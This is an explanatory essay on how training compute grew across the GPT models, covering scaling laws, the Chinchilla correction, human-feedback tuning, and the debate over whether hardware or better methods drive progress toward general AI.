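# Computing power and the path from GPT to artificial general intelligence

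## What computing power means for language models, and how much each GPT used

GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, is a series of language models, which are programs that read text and write more of it. OpenAI announced the first in June 2018. Over the next five years, the compute (amount of calculation) used to train one model grew by a factor of roughly 250,000. In the same period, the models went from producing a few coherent paragraphs to passing a simulated bar exam. Many researchers conclude that hardware drove this progress and that more of it will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Whether they are right depends partly on what "hardware" covers and partly on figures that OpenAI no longer publishes.

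### How a GPT is built

A GPT takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are random too.

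Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the longest. The program works through a very large body of text, and at each position it compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. When OpenAI announced GPT-1, it gave this as a reason to expect the method to scale well as compute and raw text became more plentiful.

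Loss measures a model's error. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers report the average loss, sometimes as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 20 words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives it a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard collection of English text. GPT-2 had scored 35.8, so the loss fell from about 3.58 to 3.02. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the way loss falls as models, data and compute grow.

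Post-training covers the later stages of training, which make the pretrained model useful, and it has changed considerably over the GPT series. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-1 on small labelled datasets for particular tasks. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it presented GPT-2 as able to summarise and translate after training only to predict the next word. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 either, but put a few worked examples into its input. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI followed GPT-4's pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and used human feedback to supply the reward.

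### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a model like GPT-3 the total follows from a short rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how the parameters should change. It costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP, because the program has to calculate both the adjustment to each parameter and the error to pass back to earlier layers. For GPT-3:

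6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own total is 3.14 × 10²³, the same number up to rounding.

"Tokens" here means all tokens processed, including repeats. Brown and colleagues sampled more heavily from the sources they thought were better, so GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how much hardware a model needed, because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. For these models, the rule counts only that share. Google's Switch Transformer has 1,500 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, yet took about a quarter of the compute to train.

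Older papers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimate in *AI and Compute* that a standard laptop would need about a year to do one petaflop/s-day of computation. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

All of this arithmetic has to come from physical chips, and four quantities decide how fast it arrives: the number of chips, the rated speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and the time. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the figures for GPT-3. The run used 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 14.8 days. Each V100 has a rated speed of 125 trillion operations per second (125 teraFLOP/s) but achieved 24.6, a utilisation of about 20%:

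10,000 chips × 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 14.8 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The same chips would have finished in under three days at full rated speed. An article on hardware and AI progress in the magazine Asterisk explains that chips fall short of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and that the waiting gets worse as more chips share the work. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, so GPT-3's was low.

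The match between the two sums is probably weaker confirmation than it looks. Patterson and colleagues credit OpenAI with measuring the speed per chip and the total FLOP, but they do not list the length of the run among the measurements. The 14.8 days may have been calculated from the other numbers.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the compute figure comes from |
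|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 100 million | about 5 GB of books | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | Published by OpenAI as 0.96 petaflop/s-days |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web text | roughly 1–4 × 10²¹ | Rough calculation from reported hardware, explained below |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.14 × 10²³ | Published by Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | possibly 175 billion | undisclosed | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Estimate by Epoch AI, marked "Speculative" |
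| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | about 13 trillion tokens, from secondhand reports | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (90% range 0.8–4.4 × 10²⁵) | Estimate by Epoch AI, marked "Speculative" |

GPT-1 was a small project by later standards. OpenAI trained it for a month on one machine with eight graphics chips, and published a calculation of the computing power used as 8 chips × 30 days × 12 teraFLOP/s × 33% utilisation.

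The figure for GPT-2 is much less certain, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whose account Willison (2026) reproduces, says the training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for seven days, at $8 an hour each. Patterson and colleagues found that a single TPU v3 chip sustained between 34 and 48 teraFLOP/s on large language models, so if each processor were one chip, GPT-2's total would be a little under 10²¹ FLOP. But $8 an hour looks like the price of a unit of several chips. Lohn and Musser's cost figures for the TPU v3 imply that $8 an hour buys a rated speed of about 420 teraFLOP/s, and one chip is rated at only 123. With four chips to a unit, the total is roughly 3 to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The entry is accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough to show that GPT-2 used far less computing power than GPT-3.

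GPT-3 kept almost the same architecture as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward scaling up of model size, data and length of training, though they also filtered the data more strictly and made it more varied. Other AI systems had already used compute on this scale before 2020. According to Epoch AI, two game-playing systems from the laboratory DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2017, before GPT-1 existed.

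OpenAI published less about its models after GPT-3. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and was based on GPT-3.5, a model whose compute Epoch AI had to estimate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* explicitly withholds that model's size, hardware, training compute and methods, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason.

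GPT-4's training compute has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for GPT-4, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put the training run at 90 to 100 days. In Epoch AI's database, a "Speculative" label means that a record could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. But the label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's compute is much narrower, at a little over a factor of two in each direction.

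If these figures are right, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Most of the increase came from using 2.5 times as many chips for about 6.4 times as long, which together give a factor of 16. The remaining factor of four came from faster chips that were kept busier. Each must have sustained roughly 100 teraFLOP/s, about four times the V100s' rate.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4. The increases in the table are uneven and average somewhat less, about 63-fold, but the order of magnitude is not in serious doubt.

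### Three things "hardware" can mean

People who argue about whether hardware drove this progress are often counting different things.

The table shows **single-run compute**, the FLOP used to train one model. It is the easiest quantity to compare across models, and scaling laws use it, but it leaves out most of the compute a developer uses.

**A developer's total compute** also includes experiments, failed attempts, reinforcement learning that never reached a released model, and the work of serving users. It usually has to be measured in dollars, because companies do not publish it in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute, which a trained model uses to produce answers. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia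 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of every range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The spending totals are uncertain because they rest on investor documents that still included projections for the last quarter, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some costs over several years. But these errors would have to be very large for the final run to be the main expense.

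Serving users also takes a lot of compute. Producing an answer requires only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model's inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 900 billion tokens for GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80–90% of all machine-learning work. Epoch AI's figures put the share at OpenAI in 2024 closer to a quarter, which fits a company still spending heavily on new models. All these uses draw on the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next hundredfold step, would have used about half of them for three months.

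Whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute than its predecessor depends on whether compute means the single run or the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less single-run compute, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch also thinks the total, including experiments, was probably higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. People can therefore cite GPT-5 as a better model made with less compute or with more, without getting the facts wrong. The methods that save compute in the final run often come from experiments that used a lot of compute.

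A developer can get more compute without cheaper or faster chips by buying more of the same ones. Compute per dollar improved slowly during much of this period. Lohn and Musser found that the A100 of 2020 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017 at standard precision, although chips that worked with shorter, less exact numbers could train models two to three times faster. They also cite a doubling of compute per dollar every three to five years over the preceding decade. The compute used for record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Cheaper chips cannot explain growth that fast, so most of it must have come from larger budgets.

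Comparisons of training costs over time can easily mix the effects of better chips and better methods. Karpathy reports that a model scoring slightly above GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests now takes about three hours to train on eight H100s and costs $73, against roughly $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. At those prices, an H100 costs $3 an hour and has a rated speed of 989 teraFLOP/s. In 2019, $8 an hour bought about 420 teraFLOP/s, so rated speed per dollar has risen about sixfold. The remaining factor of nearly a hundred would then come from better methods and data, and from keeping the chips busier. This is a rough estimate for a small model, but it suggests that a fall in total cost is little evidence of how much chips have improved unless the other causes are separated out.

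Researchers interpret this record in four broad ways. Some think compute is the main cause of progress, because models have improved steadily as developers used more of it, and they expect AGI to require still more. Others think better methods and data have mattered at least as much, citing examples such as the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT. Some doubt that larger versions of current systems will reach general intelligence, however much compute they use. Others argue that claims about the hardware AGI needs can't be tested, because the term is vague and people define it differently.

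## The view that more computing power is the main driver

A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on what 70 years of AI research had taught him. Sutton (2019) concluded that "general methods that leverage computation" are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this mostly to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers have nevertheless worked as if they would never have more of it. With a fixed amount of computation, almost the only way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem, so researchers who want results soon do that. Before long, far more computation is available, and general methods that can use it do better. Sutton therefore advises researchers to stop building in their own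 ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

GPT developers come close to following this advice. They train the model to predict text, and any grammar or arithmetic it learns comes from that training rather than from programmed rules. Sutton's economic explanation fits the GPT series less well. Most of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets, and no trend like Moore's law (the long-running fall in the cost of transistors) ensures that budgets will keep rising.

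After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the independent writer Gwern turned the lesson into a forecast about AGI in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once developers have a network design they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they only need much more hardware to train ever larger networks on varied data. On this view, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, AGI also needs the right algorithms for separate jobs, like the parts of a brain, and researchers must find them one by one. Each part is still very large, and finding it takes a lot of compute.

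Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI described current AI development similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post. In his simplified account, "first, one builds a large computer". The developer uses it to pretrain a model on a large, unstructured body of data, and only then applies prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks these later steps mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created.

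### The scaling law of 2020

OpenAI had measurements behind its bet on larger models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind every GPT, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Where the team had enough data and chose the best model size for the compute available, the loss followed a simple curve:

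loss ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, whose value depends on how the text is split into tokens. The exponent determines what extra compute buys:

- Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next factor of ten takes another 11% off what is left.
- To halve the loss, a developer needs a factor k for which k^−0.05 = ½. That gives k = 2^20, or about a million times the compute.

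By this formula, the whole 250,000-fold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would have cut the loss by about 46%.

These returns look poor but are regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending across more than six orders of magnitude, although they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A company that trusts the curve can estimate what a training run will achieve before paying for it, which is unusual in research.

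The same experiments suggested that the details of a network's design matter little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss barely changed. A network with only six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. This supports Sutton's position only for choices within one family of networks, and it provides little evidence of how much the invention of the transformer itself contributed.

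GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as the largest model Kaplan and colleagues measured, so it soon extended the curve well past their range. For GPT-3's training compute, their formula gives a loss of 1.76. A later fit by Brown and colleagues, which Gwern quotes, gives 1.73. The two teams used different text, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, Gwern had expected the curve to start bending before 100 billion parameters, and it did not.

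### The Chinchilla correction

The 2020 paper also advised developers on how to use more compute, and much of that advice turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. For a tenfold increase, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several laboratories did roughly this, training models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each.

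For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and training tokens should grow by the same factor. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues adjusted the parameters during training. Developers normally make large adjustments early in training and progressively smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. The adjustments were still large at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there, which distorted the comparison between amounts of data.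 Many of the 2020 models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that trends among small models do not carry over exactly to large ones.

Their own formula has three parts:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because no one can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training.

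DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Making Gopher larger could have lowered its loss by at most 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty rises to 0.08, but the data penalty falls to 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. According to the formula, a model of any size trained on 300 billion tokens would have had a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla.

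The difference in loss is under 3%, but Chinchilla did considerably better than Gopher on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach only 63.4%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Some of the gain may have come from a change in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. DeepMind found that the new optimiser helped in smaller models.

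The exact numbers in the formula are less certain than the equal-growth rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found that the published formula fits it poorly, so the second decimal place in the sums above is unreliable. But Hoffmann and colleagues also reached the rule in two ways that do not use the formula. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

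Developers began training models on more text relative to their size. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of 1,875 for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. That is far more than the Chinchilla rule calls for, but the rule only minimises training compute, and a small model also needs less compute each time someone uses it. Text became a second constraint alongside hardware. DeepMind estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained with at least a dozen times the compute and tokens that OpenAI used.

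The floor also limits how much further compute can lower the loss. If a developer follows the formula's best split between parameters and tokens, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. Starting from Chinchilla's level, that lowers the total loss by only about 4%, compared with 11% under Kaplan and colleagues' law. How much that 4% matters depends on what the remaining loss consists of.

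Chinchilla is mixed evidence for the view that hardware is the main driver. It confirmed that loss depends predictably on compute, and it gave developers a better formula for planning. But Chinchilla beat Gopher without any additional compute, because DeepMind had found a better way to train.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Proponents usually cite GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence that lower loss brings greater ability. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but roughly a hundred times as much compute. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams or answer analogy questions from a college entrance exam, though nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. Gwern calls this meta-learning, since the model had in effect learned how to pick up a new task, and considers it much more important than GPT-3's better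 prose.

The fall in loss behind this was modest, about 16% on the Penn Tree Bank. Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but that comparison mixes two units, bits and natural logarithms. In the same unit, the fall is about a quarter. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies a fall of between 20% and 25% for the extra compute, so the loss fell roughly as much as OpenAI expected from the law, which did not cover specific skills such as solving anagrams.

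Gwern explains the mismatch by arguing that the last improvements in prediction are the hardest and the most valuable. A model starts by learning which letters are common, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to around 5. Learning words brings it down to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. By about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and the remaining errors are rare and subtle. Always getting "he" and "she" right instead of guessing reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistakes. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead reduces it even less. Gwern estimates that people manage about 0.7 bits. The gap between a good model and a person consists largely of cases that need common sense or reasoning, so a model has to acquire these to close it.

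Scale matters here because a network can do well by memorising. It can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. When the training text contains more sums than the network can memorise, the procedure becomes the more efficient way to predict them. Gwern suggests that GPT-2 was too small, or was trained on too little text, to reach this point for learning from examples. This is plausible, but Gwern offers it as a conjecture and does not test it on GPT-2 or GPT-3.

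Pachocki's post extends the comparison to newer models. OpenAI tracks the loss of its models on a set of text that it keeps out of their training, currently its own internal code, and he lists what the models could do at successive levels:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | What Pachocki reports |
|---|---|---|
| no comparable figure | GPT-2 | Wrote coherent paragraphs |
| no comparable figure | GPT-3 | Learned a task from a few examples in the prompt |
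| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Conversed fluently, and became the basis of ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Made good use of chain-of-thought, meaning written step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | later models | Gained "transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a later model | Began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | future models | Further transformative abilities expected, of a kind he cannot name |

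Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. There is therefore a difference of about ten percentage points, by this measure, between a program that can hold a conversation and one that can settle open problems in mathematics.

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 allows a rough check. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that implies a fall in loss of about 10%, and the fall in Pachocki's figures is 8%. This is weak support, because both compute estimates are speculative and the exponent comes from web text, not code, but the two percentages could easily have differed by much more.

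Pachocki acknowledges the measure's limits. Other developers use different test data, so their figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. He does not know the lowest possible loss for this code. Chain-of-thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, so the table misses an important source of progress. No one knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A list drawn up afterwards shows that the abilities appeared as loss fell, but it is much weaker evidence that a given loss guarantees them.

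### Why many researchers expect to need more

One reason is that the returns are predictable. A new idea may not work, while larger training runs have so far reached roughly the loss expected from the scaling curve. An executive who has to justify a very large investment will probably find a larger run easier to defend.

The gains from scale are also broad. Before GPT-3, researchers typically built separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions. One pretrained model can now do all of them, and a lower loss tends to improve most tasks at once. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on only four. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described whole subfields that large models had made redundant, including the automated search for better network designs. Researchers had used a great deal of compute on that search,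 and Gwern thought they would have done better to enlarge a standard model. The essay attributes the field's progress "almost entirely" to hardware and better use of hardware. Making better use of hardware is largely a matter of methods, so this explanation also gives methods a good deal of the credit.

Some methods also need scale before they work. In experiments that Gwern cites, programs that practised on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs that practised on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. A more important example is the reasoning models that followed GPT-4. According to Pachocki, OpenAI developed them because GPT-4 turned out to be good at using chain-of-thought, so the idea depended on already having a model that good. Other advances work at small scale too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms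 advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up training on the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

Researchers themselves tend to rank hardware first, by a small margin. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to imagine a past with less of each input, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. The median answers were:

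| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as many researchers | 25% |

The wording somewhat favours hardware. If costs fall fivefold instead of twentyfold, a given budget buys a quarter as much compute, whereas respondents were asked to imagine only a halving of funding or the number of researchers. The fairest comparison is probably with algorithms, where respondents also imagined about half the progress. The gap there is 60% to 50%, which is small for a survey with a 17% response rate.

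A year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger survey that asked about the same five inputs. Cheaper hardware came first again, but algorithms fell from joint second to the bottom group, alongside researcher effort. Grace and colleagues thought the answers for the five inputs were close enough to count against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant driver. They also received suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some people misread the question. I would not put weight on the order of the inputs below first place, because it changed within a year.

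In a survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants said that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress. They answered before GPT-3 existed, so its success cannot explain their confidence in compute.

### From "needed" to "the cause", and from past to future

The survey's five medians also add up to 220%, so they cannot be shares of one total, which makes it hard to call any one input the "main" driver. Such a total would be expected if the inputs work together. A larger computer is of little use without enough text and a method that can use the extra computing power, and a good method may bring no visible improvement on a small computer. Removing either the computing power or the method would lose most of the result, so both can truthfully be called essential. GPT-4's need for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore does not show that compute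 was responsible for most of the result.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence. The loss fell both when Kaplan and colleagues raised compute with the method fixed and when Hoffmann and colleagues improved the method with compute fixed, so both compute and methods cause progress. Their shares in the GPT series depend on how much of each OpenAI added, and outsiders lack the figures for recent models. On the 2020 exponent, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would have required about 37 times as much compute. Pachocki gives no compute figure for the later model and credits the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute together.

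*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) tried to estimate statistically how much hardware and human work each contributed to progress in AI. It found that Moore's law was the dominant factor. But a model in which hardware and developers' time combine to produce new systems fit the data better than a scaling law in which compute alone determines performance.

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the ideas were available long before the hardware. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas "were all there" and that the field lacked data, compute and the conviction to combine them. Gwern also thinks that older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, would probably have worked as well but needed much more compute. If that is right, methods mostly determined how much compute progress required, and the supply of compute determined when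 progress came. The objection is even easier to reconcile with Sutton's thesis, which was always that good methods are those that improve as computation grows. But on this defence, the thesis no longer conflicts with the claim that finding such methods is the hard part.

The argument extends to AGI only if the loss keeps falling, the lower loss keeps bringing new abilities, and those abilities add up to general intelligence before money, text or chips run out. Gwern's essay lists several ways this could have failed even for GPT-3. The necessary text might not have existed, the network might have used its capacity on surface facts, or the design might have stopped improving at a low level. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025), an economist who reposted Sutton's essay, accepts that general methods with more compute keep outperforming other approaches, but asks which problems this holds for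 and what tools researchers will need for the rest.

The usual answer is that earlier predictions that scaling was about to stop have failed. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of scaling. Models that resolve open problems in mathematics plainly exceed those limits. They are not a clean test of size alone, however, because OpenAI also trained its later models specifically to reason.

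Forecasts based on hardware have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2023, Asterisk considered a scenario in which slow memory chips held back training and delayed GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

Gwern's forecasts from 2022 have a mixed record. Gwern suggested that automated theorem proving was close to a sudden improvement, which looks very good now. Gwern also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, but the release of ChatGPT proved this wrong within months. A third forecast, that sufficiently large vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images, is marked as unproven in Gwern's later notes. The scaling laws did not settle any of these questions because they only forecast loss, and Gwern wrote "I don't know" in the 2020 essay in answer to the question of what larger models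 would learn.

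## The view that better methods and data did as much as hardware

People who credit methods as much as hardware usually start with ChatGPT. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, GPT-3 was already two and a half years old. GPT-3 only continues text, so it treats a request as more text to continue. In OpenAI's example, a user tells GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it produces similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. ChatGPT would explain the moon landing. OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow instructions.

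### What human feedback added to GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe that training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The team then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of a new set of prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).
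3. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the program shifted the parameters towards answers with high scores. A penalty kept the model close to where it stood after the first step. Without one, a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3's smaller versions were trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the full model, so pretraining the small model took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/130 as much as GPT-3. The reward model used to tune it had 6 billion parameters and also needed pretraining. Including that compute, the gap is still a factor of about 24.

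Raters preferred the full-size tuned model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for that model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. So with less than 2% more compute, plus the contractors' wages, OpenAI got an improvement that a hundredfold increase in model size had not produced.

However, the raters were judging whether an answer did what the customer wanted, not how much the model knew. The tuned models initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team had to mix ordinary pretraining text back in to recover most of the loss. Size still mattered, since raters preferred the large tuned model to the small one. The experiment is strong evidence that methods can matter more than scale for usefulness, but much weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge.

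Defenders of the hardware view, including Pachocki, reply that tuning only draws out what the model learned in pretraining. Pachocki concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new algorithms can blur the line between the two phases. The InstructGPT results partly support the reply. The tuned model's win rate against plain GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a well-designed prompt with examples, so a user could get some of the missing helpfulness with a better prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes producing a good answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

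The reply works less well for later reasoning models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that OpenAI's o1 has almost the same pretraining loss as the earlier GPT-4o but is much more capable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

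If "latent" covers anything a model can do after further training, no result could count against the claim that GPT-4o already had o1's abilities in latent form. It is more useful to ask what users would have had without the tuning. For several years, they would have had much less capable models. Post-training also depends on hardware, since reasoning models use a lot of compute during this training and more to produce long answers.

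### Dividing progress between compute and methods

To compare hardware with methods, researchers convert both into one unit. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the compute, it is worth as much as a tripling of hardware. Suppose a developer gets ten times the compute and also makes training three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by 10 × 3 = 30 times. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

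hardware's share = log 10 ÷ log 30 = 1 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 68%

About two thirds of the gain comes from hardware and one third from efficiency.

The best-known early estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023 on standard text collections, including the Penn Treebank. The law includes the year of publication and treats parameters and training text as slightly more effective each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Because the year stands in for everything that improved over time, the estimate also includes better training data, to the extent that it lowered the loss on those texts.

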